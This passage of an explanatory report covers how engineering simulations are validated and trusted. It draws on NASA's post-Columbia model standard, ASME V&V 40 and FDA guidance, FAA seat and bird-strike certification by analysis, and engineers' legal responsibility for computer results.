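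To find errors in the equations, an engineer has to compare the model with a test. V&V 20 provides a way to do this that takes account of doubts about both. Suppose a model predicts that a part will reach 212°C, and a thermometer in the test reads 200°C. The difference is 12°C, but not all of it necessarily comes from the equations. The engineer estimates three other sources of disagreement:

- 4°C from the mesh and other numerical approximations
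- 6°C from the inputs, such as the heating power and the properties of the metal
- 5°C from the measurement.

If these are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of the squares:

$$\sqrt{4^2 + 6^2 + 5^2} = 8.8$$

The model's error is therefore about 12 ± 8.8°C, or between 3 and 21°C, so the model probably predicts too high a temperature. For a part that must stay cool, this error is in the safe direction.

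The strength of this conclusion depends on what the three numbers mean. If each is one standard deviation, the range has only about a two-in-three chance of containing the model's error. For 95% confidence the engineer has to double the uncertainty, which widens the range to about −6 to 30°C. That range includes zero, so the model might have no error, or might even predict too low a temperature.

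A poor test also makes it harder to find fault with a model. If the measurement uncertainty were 20°C instead of 5°C, the combined uncertainty would be 21°C, and the 12°C difference would fall well inside it. Someone could describe that as agreement, although the test could not have detected an error of 12°C. A claim that a model "agrees with experiment" is therefore of little use unless the uncertainty is reported with it.

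V&V 20 applies only at the conditions of the test. An engineer who wants to use the model at a higher power or on a part with a different shape has to judge how the model's error might change. NASA had recently made a serious mistake in this kind of judgment.

### Columbia's foam strike

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia 81 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

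While Columbia was in orbit, engineers at Boeing, a contractor on the shuttle program, estimated the damage with a formula called Crater. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers on the Apollo program developed the formula in 1966 for pits made by tiny meteoroids. Others adapted it between 1979 and 1985 to the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. They checked it by firing pieces of foam, ice and other debris, none larger than 3 cubic inches (49 cubic centimetres), at single tiles. Nobody tested larger pieces, because engineers did not believe they could hit the shuttle.

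The piece of foam that hit Columbia had a volume of about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that of the largest piece in the tests. In Crater's formula, the depth of the damage is proportional to the diameter of the debris if its shape, material and speed stay the same. The formula's range for diameter ended at 2 inches, but the analysis used 6. The engineer who ran the analysis had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it for this piece of foam.

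Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the thickness of the tile, which would expose the aluminum underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the depth in the small tests and did not account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), Boeing's slides from January 23, concluded that the dense layer would survive "even for worst case."

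In the same slides, the engineers noted that no one had tested foam against the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. For that material they had another formula, based on ice projectiles that researchers had fired in 1984. According to the formula, a strike at more than 15 degrees would break through. One of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting the edge at 21 degrees. Since foam is less dense than ice, the analysts concluded that it would not penetrate, and did no further analysis of the edge. In findings that Spaceflight Now published, the board concluded that the foam had critically damaged the front edge.

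Two calculations pointed toward danger, and the engineers used their judgment to set both aside, so this was not the usual case of trusting a computer too much. Neither formula was good evidence in either direction for debris of that size. But the Crater result was a reason to find out more, and the team asked for pictures of the wing from military cameras. Managers cancelled the request. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they also never received a full account of the assumptions and uncertainty in the analysis.

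Finite-element programs that could handle larger debris already existed, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them because comparing them with tests would take time. After the accident, engineers fired foam at a real wing panel at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas and matched a finite-element model to the result. According to *Test and Analysis Correlation of Foam Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing*, this success led engineers to use the program to predict how hard a strike from foam, ice or other debris the wing could withstand.

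### NASA's standard

In January 2004 a NASA review of the lessons from the Columbia accident called for an agency-wide standard on models and simulations. NASA issued an interim version in December 2006 and a permanent one in July 2008, and revised it in 2016 and 2024. According to a presentation (NASA 2010), the standard also responded to the chief engineer's observation that NASA increasingly relied on simulation to verify its systems, including where tests of even major parts were "difficult at best."

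The 2024 version has 43 requirements, which cover what engineers have to do and report, "not how it is to be done," so they still need something like V&V 20 for the calculations. A project has to follow the standard only if its managers or NASA's directives specify it, and NASA's technical authority for the project can approve changes.

To decide how strictly to apply the requirements, NASA suggests rating each use of a model on two scales from 1 to 5. One is the consequence of a wrong decision, from negligible to catastrophic. The other is the model's influence on the decision, from "negligible" if engineers already have ample flight or test data from the real system to "controlling" if they have only the model. Of the 25 combinations, NASA marks six as clear candidates for following every requirement, leaves nine to the discretion of managers and the technical authority, and sees no strong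 need in the other ten. A model falls in the strictest group, where the Columbia analysis would have belonged, if a wrong decision could be catastrophic and the model supplies at least about half of the evidence.

NASA engineers also grade the evidence. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, described an early form of their scale, which compares the rigor a decision needs with the rigor the work achieved. In the current version, engineers can grade a model from 0 to 4 on each of several factors, such as data quality, verification and validation. They then grade each use of the model separately, including whether it suits the purpose and how well they know the inputs. Crater might have scored reasonably on the first assessment for small debris, but its use for Columbia would have scored badly on the second.

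NASA advises against combining the levels into one score. An average would let excellent verification hide the absence of any validation. The standard also recommends that reports include dissenting technical opinions and list the physical effects the analysis left out.

NASA's standard calls for more evidence as a model's influence on a decision rises. But by NASA's definition, a model controls a decision when nobody has measurements from the real system or a similar one, so validation evidence is hardest to get when the standard calls for the most. The standard can still require engineers to tell the decision-maker that tests are missing, which would have helped Columbia's managers.

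### V&V 40 and medical devices

ASME's 2018 standard for medical devices, V&V 40, is built around the same two questions. It calls the combination of influence and consequence "model risk." The higher the model risk, the more evidence the company should provide. Requiring full evidence for every model would be expensive and discourage companies from using simulation for small decisions, while a low fixed requirement would be dangerous for important ones.

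The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before companies can sell them, recognized the standard and issued its own guidance in November 2023. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar on the guidance, explains its nine steps:

1. State the question, which must be about the real device or patient and not the model.
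2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will help to answer the question.
3. Rate the model risk.
4. Choose the kinds of evidence to collect.
5. Decide how rigorous each kind should be.
6. Explain why the plan would be enough.
7. Carry it out.
8. Judge whether the results are good enough.
9. Write a report.

The agency recommends asking for its comments after the sixth step, before the company has spent money on tests that may not satisfy it.

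Take a stent, a small metal tube that holds an artery open. Every heartbeat squeezes it slightly, so the metal could eventually crack from fatigue. The FDA warns against a question as broad as "is the device safe?" A better one is whether the stent will resist fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads it is likely to meet. A broken stent could seriously injure the patient, so the consequence is high in each of these cases, and only the influence changes:

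| How the company uses the model | Influence | Stents to test when validating the model |
|---|---|---|
| To explain results after the laboratory has tested every size | Low | Perhaps one |
| To find the worst size, so that the laboratory tests only that one | Medium | Several |
| To replace the laboratory fatigue tests | High | Enough for statistics |

These ratings are illustrations, because the FDA does not set the level of evidence for any type of submission. In the second case, if the model picks the wrong size, the laboratory will never test the weakest stent. This case would be easy to rate too low because the final decision still rests on a physical test.

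The same model can also be good enough for one design and inadequate for another. Suppose tests show that the metal can withstand a strain of 0.60% for the life of the stent, and validation tests suggest that the real strain could be up to 20% higher than the model predicts. If the predicted strain is 0.40%, the real strain should be at most 0.48%, which is safe. If the prediction for a second design is 0.55%, the real strain could be 0.66%, and the stent could break. The FDA advises companies to compare predictions with safety thresholds in this way in the eighth step.

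V&V 40 mostly assumes that a company will validate its model with a controlled laboratory test. That works for a question such as how much a metal implant heats up during a magnetic resonance scan, which would be very hard to measure in patients. It works less well for software that models an individual patient from scans to help a doctor choose a treatment. The FDA therefore described eight categories of evidence, including comparisons with data from animals, patients, and whole populations. It recommends at least some evidence that the software is correct, some on the numerical error, and some that the model reproduces the real world.

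Companies were using V&V 40 before the guidance came out. *Credibility assessment process in regulatory submissions* (Hariharan and Morrison, 2019) describes a case in which FDA staff worked closely with a manufacturer to apply the standard to a real submission.

The guidance covers only models based on physical principles, not purely statistical or machine-learning models, but a later FDA draft on AI uses the same two scales, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*.

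### Who decides how much is enough

The procedures give numbers for the mesh error and the difference between the simulation and a test, but people still choose which quantity to compare, which tests resemble the real use, how to rate the simulation's influence on the decision, and how much error to tolerate. ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation* describes V&V 40 as a framework and "not a step-by-step manual." The FDA told companies that the final decision about the evidence requires clinical and engineering judgment.

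ASME had dealt with a similar problem in the 1960s by writing its own judgments into a table of stress categories. A table was practical because most pressure vessels have the same features, such as nozzles and domed ends. The FDA reviews devices as different as blood pumps and bone screws, so a comparable table would be enormous and soon out of date. Without one, two reviewers may ask for different amounts of evidence for similar devices.

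A more serious objection is that the company rates its own model. A manufacturer that wants to avoid expensive tests has a reason to call the model's influence "medium" when it is high. The FDA can reject the rating, and because it offers early comments, it can do so before the company collects the evidence. NASA relies on its technical authority for the same purpose. Both checks work only if the reviewer understands the model well enough to disagree with the rating, which is also why earthquake codes brought in outside experts.

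### Blind predictions

Prediction contests give some idea of how much the analyst's choices affect the result. The organizers test a structure, give contestants its dimensions, materials and loads, and keep the measured response secret until everyone has submitted a prediction. Contestants therefore cannot tune their models to match it, a temptation NAFEMS warned about.

In September 2010, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, shook a full-size concrete bridge column on a large moving platform. The column was 1.2 metres across and 7.2 metres tall, and it carried a 230-tonne concrete block. The researchers subjected it to six earthquake motions, beginning with a gentle one and ending with the column close to collapse.

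*Blind Prediction of a Full-Scale RC Bridge Column Tested Under Dynamic Conditions* (Bianchi, Sousa and Pinho, 2011) describes one entry, which required several modeling choices that V&V 10 would not have settled. The team divided the column into eight elements and its cross-section into 300 fibers that could yield or crush separately, and treated the footing as perfectly rigid. To keep the calculation numerically stable, they ignored the tensile strength of the concrete and added a little extra damping.

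The calculated movement at the top and force at the base matched the measurements fairly well in size and timing for four of the six motions. Bianchi and colleagues did not show the other two. The result is encouraging because the column had gone far beyond the elastic range. But this is one team's account of its own entry, so we cannot tell from it how widely the competitors' answers varied. The task was also easier than design. The contestants knew the strength of the materials and received the recorded motion of the platform before their final prediction, while a designer has to guess which steel the builder will use and what the next earthquake will be like.

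A later contest tested predictions closer to those designers need. The organizers built a small podium, an aluminum slab on four steel tubes that could rock, and shook it with two sets of 100 artificial earthquakes. Contestants had to predict the statistical distribution of the slab's movement instead of its response to one motion, and they did so relatively well. *Shake table testing of a rocking podium* (2020) found no clear advantage for either of the two main types of simulation. Performance depended on the inputs and assumptions. Contestants who left out Rayleigh damping, a common mathematical shortcut for the energy a structure loses as it moves, made better predictions.

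This finding weakens the case for approving programs, as Hong Kong does, because two users of the same program can get answers of very different quality. It supports judging each use of a model separately, as NASA and the FDA do. An engineer who has always added Rayleigh damping might not think of it as an assumption, and so might not list it for a reviewer.

TU Delft, a Dutch university, also ran a contest on concrete structures, with separate prizes for computer models and analytical calculations. The organizers wrote that predicting the behavior had "turned out to be challenging."

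In 2018 the Applied Technology Council, a US engineering research organization, held a two-phase contest to predict the behavior of steel columns. For the second phase, it gave contestants the measured behavior of one column to find out how much a single known result reduces the uncertainty in predicting others. Aircraft manufacturers are in a similar position when they modify a tested wing, and the FAA's rules for derivative designs depend on the original wing's test results being a good guide to the modified wing's behavior.

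## Simulation in place of aircraft tests, 2003 to 2026

Since 1988, US rules for airliners have required manufacturers to crash-test their seats. Technicians bolt the seat to a sled, strap in a dummy and decelerate the sled as in a crash. In the forward test, the deceleration must peak at at least 16 times gravity.

Under the rule, section 25.562, a seat must pass the tests or qualify by "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat", according to the FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012). At first, there was no agreed method for such an analysis. When the FAA proposed a similar rule for small airplanes in 1986, it said there was not enough data to let analysis replace tests. In 2000, after industry lobbying, Congress told the agency to work with manufacturers on streamlining seat certification. The FAA's first guidance on computer models,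 *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2003), used a method developed by a consortium of companies, universities and government agencies.

### What a seat model has to match

A manufacturer still has to crash-test a baseline seat, usually the most critical one in a family of similar seats. It can then validate a computer model against that test and use the model to choose the worst case for a further test or to replace the test of a modified seat.

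The model has to reproduce the behavior of the dummy, not of a person. One of the main results is the head injury criterion (HIC), which the rule limits to 1,000 units:

$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\;(t_2-t_1)\left(\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a\,dt\right)^{2.5}$$

Here $a$ is the deceleration of the head in multiples of gravity, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end of the impact in seconds. A steady 60g for 0.03 seconds gives 837 units, and 65g gives 1,022. Because the deceleration is raised to the power of 2.5, an 8% error in it becomes a 22% error in the result.

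The FAA revised its guidance in 2018 and amended it in November 2024. The current version, the FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018) as amended, differs from the original mainly in its treatment of head injury:

| Result | Limit in the rule | Model must match the test within (2003) | Model must match the test within (now) | Highest prediction a manufacturer should use (2003) | Highest prediction a manufacturer should use (now) |
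|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head injury | 1,000 units | 50 units | 100 units | 700 units | 890 units |
| Compression of the spine | 1,500 lb (6.7 kN) | 10% | 10% | 1,500 lb | 1,430 lb |
| Main loads on the floor | None | 10% | 10% | None | None |

The manufacturer and the FAA can agree on other values before a project starts.

The figures of 890 and 1,430 come from the scatter in physical tests. When engineers repeat a test on the same seat cushion, the spine load varies by about ±125 pounds, which the FAA converts to a standard deviation of 42 pounds. For 95% confidence that the true load is below 1,500 pounds, the measured or predicted load must be at least 1.645 standard deviations, or about 70 pounds, below that figure. Head injury results vary by about ±200 units, and the same calculation takes 110 units off the limit of 1,000.

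This margin covers variation between tests, but not errors in the model. If a model gives a lower result than the test, a manufacturer that used the older type of dummy has to lower its ceiling by the difference, but one that used the newer type does not. Suppose a model predicts a result 100 units too low, the most the FAA normally accepts, and the error carries over to the modified seat. A prediction of 890 would then correspond to a typical test result of 990. Given the FAA's figure for scatter, more than four in ten tests would exceed the legal limit.

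The wider tolerance of 100 units is still easy to defend, because two tests of identical seats can differ by more than 50, and no model can match both. The FAA generally holds that a model need not match a test more closely than the test itself is accurate. Its European counterpart, EASA, cautions in *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a draft memorandum on structures, that this is correct only if the test data are of the highest possible quality. Otherwise a manufacturer could make validation easier by testing carelessly.

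### How far a model may go from the tested seat

The FAA will not accept a model validated only against another model. Otherwise, a manufacturer could validate each new model against the previous one, moving a little further each time from the last seat that was crash-tested. A test of a four-legged seat cannot validate a model of a three-legged one, and a forward test cannot validate predictions for a vertical impact. The manufacturer also has to run new tests if it significantly changes the material of the seat's floor attachments or how they transfer load, and usually if the occupant's head would strike something much faster than before.

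Within a family of seats, the permitted change depends on each part's margin of safety, which is its strength divided by the load on it, minus 1. A part that can carry 1.4 times its load has a margin of 0.4.

| Margin in the tested seat | Lowest margin in the modified seat |
|---|---|
| 1.0 or more | 0.5 |
| Between 0.5 and 1.0 | Half the original margin |
| 0.5 or less | Three-quarters of the original margin, and at least 0.1 |

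A margin of 0.4 can therefore drop to 0.3, while a margin of 1.2 can drop to 0.5. This gives designers the least freedom where a small error in the model could hide a failure.

### Seat models that were wrong

*M&S Issues in the FAA* (Pellettiere and Moorcroft, 2023) describes several projects in which manufacturers tried to show that simulation could replace tests. Pellettiere and Moorcroft, two FAA crash specialists giving their own views, wrote that the FAA had approved no unsafe design as a result of these projects.

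One company asked the FAA to approve its modeling manual. Three groups (an in-house team, a supplier and a consultant) used it to model the same seat, and each was supposed to predict a critical result within 10%. Their answers were 115%, 60% and 85% of the permitted limit, so the seat failed in one analysis and passed in the other two. As in the rocking podium contest, the result depended heavily on the analyst's choices, even though these three groups all used the same manual.

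Another manufacturer's simulation predicted that its seat would stay attached to the floor, but the seat broke loose in the physical test, which was run in parallel as the official route to approval. The model's mesh was too coarse at the fitting that held the seat to the floor track to predict the failure. The manufacturer said that its process had worked because the test had caught the error, but the FAA replied that the process it had been asked to approve did not include a test.

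A third model predicted 95% of a limit, but the test gave 50%. The company had followed its own standard for mesh size, and the mesh was again too coarse. It then proposed a new standard based on the mesh whose result came closest to the test, without studying whether the results converged on either mesh. NAFEMS warns against this kind of tuning.

Some applicants also misunderstood what validation was for. The FAA gave one applicant three test results of 1,405, 1,350 and 1,305 pounds. The applicant compared its prediction of 1,450 pounds with the closest result and reported a difference of less than 50 pounds. When the FAA gave another applicant a challenge problem, the applicant said it needed the test data before it could start the model.

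Even a good model is accurate only for certain results. In one of Pellettiere and Moorcroft's examples, the model predicted peak spinal compression within 7%, but its figure for spinal bending was off by 49%. The error did not matter for certification because the rule limits only compression. Pellettiere and Moorcroft advise engineers to replace "I have a validated model" with a statement of what the model can predict and under what conditions.

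### Approving data and not programs

Patrick Safarian, an FAA fatigue specialist, said at a conference in 2018, "The FAA approves the data, not the analytical technique," according to Digital Engineering's *Live from CAASE*. The FAA has no list of approved analysis tools, and the only software it approves is the software that flies in the airplane. EASA does not approve analysis programs either. The FAA can accept a method for a particular purpose, but the applicant has to prove that the method is accurate or conservative enough. Safarian noted in the abstract of his talk, *Requirements of Certification by Analysis*, that every regulation allowing analysis in place of a test requires validation first.

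Hong Kong's building department accepts programs in advance, whereas the FAA's practice focuses attention on the particular calculation. The seat projects support the FAA's approach, since none of their errors came from a defect in a commercial program.

In 2003 the FAA offered manufacturers a written record that a seat model could generate certification data, so that they would not have to prove it again at another FAA office. The record would identify the software version and any limits on the model's use. A manufacturer that changes the version or the computer should now validate the model again. Some companies also want the FAA to approve their manuals, so that it does not have to examine each model from the beginning. By 2023 several were close to approval, although the round robin had shown that a manual can leave the most important choices open.

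If no program is approved in advance, an official must be able to judge each analysis. In 2012 Farina, of the FAA's Los Angeles office, wrote in *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods For Aircraft Seat Certification* that his branch had no experience in this area and was unfamiliar with the agency's seat guidance, then nine years old. According to FAA slides from the same month, *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2012), use of the guidance would evolve as industry and the agency "get smart" on this kind of modeling. The FAA has since used pilot projects and challenge problems to find out what applicants can do, but Pellettiere and Moorcroft still listed reviewers' capabilities among the things to consider.

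### Bird strikes and the 787's fuselage

Airliners must also survive hitting birds. *Bird strike damage*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the tail to withstand an 8-pound (3.6 kg) bird at the airplane's design cruising speed at sea level. At 340 knots, the bird would carry about 55 kilojoules of energy, as much as a one-tonne car at 38 km/h.

The FAA's *Structures* (2025), a course for engineers who review data on the agency's behalf, covers four ways to comply with bird-strike rules: testing, validated analysis, similarity to an earlier design, and shielding by other structure that a bird cannot penetrate. The corresponding rule for large helicopters, *Bird strike* (1996), is more explicit about analysis, requiring a manufacturer that does not test the structure itself to base the analysis on tests of "sufficiently representative structures of similar design".

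At bird-strike speeds a bird behaves much like a fluid, so the analyst has to combine a model of a splashing liquid with one of a structure that bends and breaks. EASA suggests first comparing video of the test with the simulation, to see whether the bird breaks up and the structure responds the same way in both, but it usually expects a numerical comparison too. It also uses bird strikes as an example of going too far beyond the evidence. A model validated on a metal structure needs new tests before it is used on a composite one, because failure starts and progresses differently in composites.

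Boeing faced this problem on a larger scale with the 787, whose fuselage is mostly composite. The FAA required Boeing to show that if the airplane hit the ground, the floor and luggage racks would hold, passengers would not break their backs, and they would have room to get out. According to Safarian, the requirement was an impact at 30 feet per second (9.1 m/s), but the test facility was only tall enough to reach 22 feet per second (6.7 m/s). Boeing's simulation matched the tests at that speed.

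A drop from about 7.5 feet gives an impact speed of 22 feet per second, and 30 feet per second needs a drop from about 14 feet. Impact energy increases with the square of the speed, so the model had to predict an impact with 86% more energy than the test. This was a reasonable use of simulation, because the structure and the direction of impact were the same. But a part that bends at 22 feet per second may break at 30, so the model's agreement with the test is weaker evidence of its accuracy at 30 than at 20.

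### Loads, vibration and flight

EASA's memorandum covers most structural subjects, including strength, fatigue, emergency landings, the loads on an airplane in flight, and flutter (a vibration that feeds on the airflow and can destroy a wing). It gives typical values for acceptable agreement with tests:

- 5% for how far a structure deforms
- 10% for stresses and strains
- 10% for the natural frequencies at which an airplane vibrates, measured by shaking it on the ground.

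EASA does not treat these as fixed criteria. It also asks whether the new use falls inside the range of the validation tests, partly outside it, or entirely outside it. EASA considers uses partly outside the range the hardest to judge, and an airplane with a higher design weight is often one of them. One option is to set a threshold in advance, for example 80% of the highest allowable strain, and to test further if the prediction exceeds it. Manufacturers also have to add up the effects of small changes, since each might look too minor to need a test.

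EASA published the draft for comment in July 2020, and its *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* still listed it as under review in December 2025.

Flight tests are harder to replace. A manufacturer has to show, for example, that the airplane stays stable with an engine out at a particular speed, altitude and bank angle. Alonso, a contributor to a NASA-sponsored guide to certification by analysis, told Aerospace America that predictions for many of the required conditions are not accurate enough to replace flight testing, and that nobody knows the margin of error. Turbulence is part of the reason. EASA notes that models of turbulent flow are only approximations, because nobody fully understands turbulence.

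Guidance on flight has therefore mostly been about preparing for the future. The NASA-sponsored *A Guide for Aircraft Certification by Analysis* (Mauery and eight co-authors, 2021) set out a 20-year vision. *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification* (2021), a recommended practice for industry, was written for "future potential applications". For helicopters, *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) starts from the individual flight rules and calls for engineers to judge a simulation's influence (as NASA and the FDA do), predictability and credibility.

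### The case for fewer tests, and what tests still find

Manufacturers' main argument for simulation is cost. Chisholm, Chapman and colleagues explain in *Smarter Testing Through Simulation for Efficient Design and Attainment of Regulatory Compliance* that tests of medium-sized pieces such as joints and panels typically account for more than half of Boeing's structural testing costs. These tests also come late, when an unexpected failure can force an expensive redesign. Boeing wants to simulate before it tests, and to replace some complex specimens with simpler ones that fail in the same way.

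To do that, engineers have to know in advance how the complex piece will fail, and the designers of the C-17's wing did not. Chisholm and colleagues acknowledge that most of Boeing's validated methods hold only in specific areas of the design space, and that new materials or layouts need more tests.

The savings can also be small for companies that change their designs quickly. Farina reported that two seat manufacturers could deliver a new configuration in as little as three months, but that modeling their current design took a long time and they were unwilling to create a new modeling team.

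There is also a safety argument for simulation. Engineers can examine many more conditions on a computer than in a laboratory, and Safarian thought they could learn much more from a well-validated analysis than from a test. Some flight tests are dangerous. In April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed in New Mexico during a test of takeoffs with one engine at reduced power, killing all four people on board. A simulation would have put nobody at risk, but one that used Gulfstream's estimate of the wing's stall angle near the ground would have shown a safe takeoff, because the wing stalled at a lower angle than the company had estimated.

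EASA agrees that simulation can make airplanes safer, but warns that modern programs are "deceivingly simple to use" and that users without experience or relevant test data can easily get wrong results. Safarian wanted manufacturers to use more analysis but did not expect it ever to be the only method.

Farina described a seat that passed its manufacturer's earlier tests but failed when the FAA came to watch, and asked whether a model would have predicted the failure. A model of the intended design gives the same answer every time. If the seats differed slightly in materials or assembly, or the technicians seated the dummy differently, the model would have needed to include that variation to predict the failure. Pellettiere and Moorcroft found that on one cushion, a one-inch difference in how far the dummy had sunk in at the start could change the spine load by 400 pounds. Manufacturers can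 simulate such differences once they know about them, but they learn how large they are by testing the same seat more than once.

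## Who signs the calculation and who pays when it is wrong

The FAA approves a manufacturer's data, not the program that produced it, so the manufacturer is responsible for any errors in the program's results. For pressure vessels, ASME likewise holds engineers responsible for the assumptions in a program and for how they apply it.

The foreword to ASME's *Rules for Construction of Nuclear Facility Components* (2023) states that the Code "is not a handbook" and cannot replace education, experience and engineering judgment. It allows engineers to use judgment where the Code has no rule, but never to overrule a mandatory requirement. If a mandatory equation requires a 60 mm wall and a finite-element program shows that 50 mm would be safe, the vessel still needs 60 mm.

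According to ASME, the foreword is not part of the standard, may not have gone through public review, and contains no requirements for complying with it. The Code's best-known sentence about computers appears there, so it is a warning, like the advice in the FAA's circular on aircraft structures. The binding duties come from the documents that engineers sign and from the law on negligence and licensing.

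### The specification and the report

Licensed engineers had to certify both the buyer's design specification and the manufacturer's design report for reactor vessels, and later for ordinary vessels designed by analysis. The design report shows by calculation that the vessel can withstand the specified service conditions within the Code's limits.

Separate documents make it easier to find out who made a mistake. If the buyer specifies 5,000 cycles and the vessel cracks after 20,000, the buyer either understated the service or kept using the vessel too long. If it cracks after 3,000, the fault is probably in the report, the steel or the welding. In 2017 ASME dropped both certifications for many vessels in the thicker-walled class, which suggests that it regarded the signatures partly as a condition for using a thinner wall.

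Vessels designed by formula needed neither document. In the 1989 talk to boiler inspectors, Jones proposed requiring both for vessels with quick-opening closures, the large doors on autoclaves and similar equipment. Operators open these doors on every cycle, and the Code's formulas were not meant for such complex parts. The owner would file a specification signed by an engineer who knew the subject, and the designer would file a signed analysis. The owner would then record how the vessel was used, compare the record with the specification, and repair or retire the vessel at the end of its calculated life.

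Jones's company did such analyses, so it stood to gain from the proposal, but analyzing a closure 15 feet (4.6 metres) across had cost about $15,000, a small part of the vessel's price. Jones would also have exempted existing designs with a good safety record. The record of how a vessel is used matters most, because an engineer signs the fatigue calculation once, while the vessel may run for decades in ways the engineer did not expect.

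The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which writes the main US bridge design code, makes the designer responsible for using computer programs properly and interpreting their results. The contract documents should also name the program, its version and its release date. According to AASHTO's commentary, this allows bridges designed with the program to be traced if someone later finds a fault in it. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no such records and had to ask every reactor owner which method its pipe-stress programs had used.

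### What a seal commits an engineer to

US states require a licensed engineer to be in responsible charge of engineering work that affects public safety. This engineer directs the work, seals the drawings and takes responsibility for them. One of the clearest rulings on what responsible charge means followed a collapse that did not involve computers.

In July 1981 two suspended walkways fell in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people. A change to the hanging rods had doubled the load on a connection, and the structural engineers had approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connection could carry it. Missouri revoked the licenses of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer. They argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. In 1988 the Missouri Court of Appeals held that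 custom could not relieve them of a responsibility that the licensing law gave them.

An engineer who blamed a program would have a weaker argument than one who blamed the fabricator, because the fabricator was a company that could employ engineers and be sued, while a program cannot hold a license or accept responsibility.

Hoke, discussing the Hartford arena, took the American Society of Civil Engineers' ethics rule that members work only within their competence to mean that they must also do the work competently. On this reading, an engineer can break the rule while working in a familiar field. The Hartford designers relied on a program without knowing enough to judge whether it suited the roof, and they neither checked its results with their own calculations nor asked another specialist to do so.

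### Engineers who sign for the FAA

In aviation, the person who approves a stress analysis for the government may work for the company that produced it. The FAA appoints private engineers, called designated engineering representatives, to approve technical data on its behalf. Since 2005 it has also delegated authority to organizations, including Boeing, which choose employees to act for the agency. This gives the FAA far more people who know the design well than it could hire, but they check work that their employer's schedule depends on.

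Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people and exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Boeing's safety assessment of a new flight-control function assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and correct it within seconds, but neither crew regained control. The House committee that investigated also reported that 39% of respondents to a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure.

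Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each employee a company selects to do delegated work. Supervisors at airliner manufacturers who interfere with these employees face civil penalties. For critical design features of airliners, the FAA may not delegate a finding of compliance until it has itself reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave.

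The third restriction separates the assumptions of an analysis from the rest of it. A company's own engineers can check whether a calculation follows from its assumptions as well as the FAA can, and often better. But they are in a worse position than the FAA to question an assumption their colleagues have already built into the airplane.

### Negligence and the standard of care

Licensing boards can take away an engineer's right to practice, but compensation usually depends on contracts and the law of negligence. Someone who sues an engineer for negligence generally has to prove four things:

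- The engineer owed them a duty of care.
- The engineer's work fell below the standard of care.
- This caused the harm.
- They suffered a loss that the law compensates.

*Ethically Understanding The Role of Computer Software In Engineering Calculation* (Maschke, 2006) describes the standard of care as what a reasonable engineer in the industry would do. An engineer whose model was wrong is therefore not automatically negligent, and might win a negligence case if they checked the model as carefully as competent colleagues would have.

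The standard of care can also require an engineer to use a computer. In Maschke's example, an engineer designing a tall building in an earthquake zone uses simplified hand calculations to check only a few of the members that resist sideways forces. This would fall below the standard, because a reasonable engineer would analyze the whole system by computer.

Following the profession's usual practice may not fully protect an engineer from liability, either. The T.J. Hooper case of 1932 concerned two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because the crews had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the federal appeals court in New York still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available safety device. Courts do give more weight to custom when they judge professionals.

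Maschke argues that engineers are liable for the procedures a program uses to get its results, although many engineers assume their duty ends once they have built the model correctly. Laurie and Becker, in *Responsible Use of Computer Technology by Engineers*, call engineers "prime targets" of claims over construction failures that computers help to cause. That makes sense, since the engineer has signed the drawings and usually carries insurance, while a license agreement protects the software company.

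The Hartford case never produced a judgment on these questions because the parties settled out of court about six years after the roof fell. A settlement pays the losses sooner, but it leaves no ruling on how far an engineer may trust a program, so later engineers learn less from the case.

### Why code writers and agencies seldom pay

ASME says that it does not approve or endorse any item, does not rule on whether a particular component may be built, and directs questions about compliance to the manufacturer. It accepts responsibility only for interpretations of the Code issued under its official procedures.

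In 1982 the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law for an interpretation of its Code. In 1971 a company called Hydrolevel was selling a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that dealt with such devices. He helped draft a question to ASME, and the subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply that the competitor used to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the Code. The Court held ASME liable because the men had acted with its apparent authority.

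The case concerned the abuse of a rule to harm a competitor. US courts have seldom made a standards body pay for a safety rule that was technically wrong, although some have found that an organization owed a duty to the people its standards were meant to protect. The usual argument against liability is that volunteers would stop writing codes, which would leave the public less safe. The argument for it is that a code committee decides once for thousands of designs, and nobody else can correct the decision. Such committees produced ASME's table of stress categories and the formula that overestimated the strength of Sleipner's wall.

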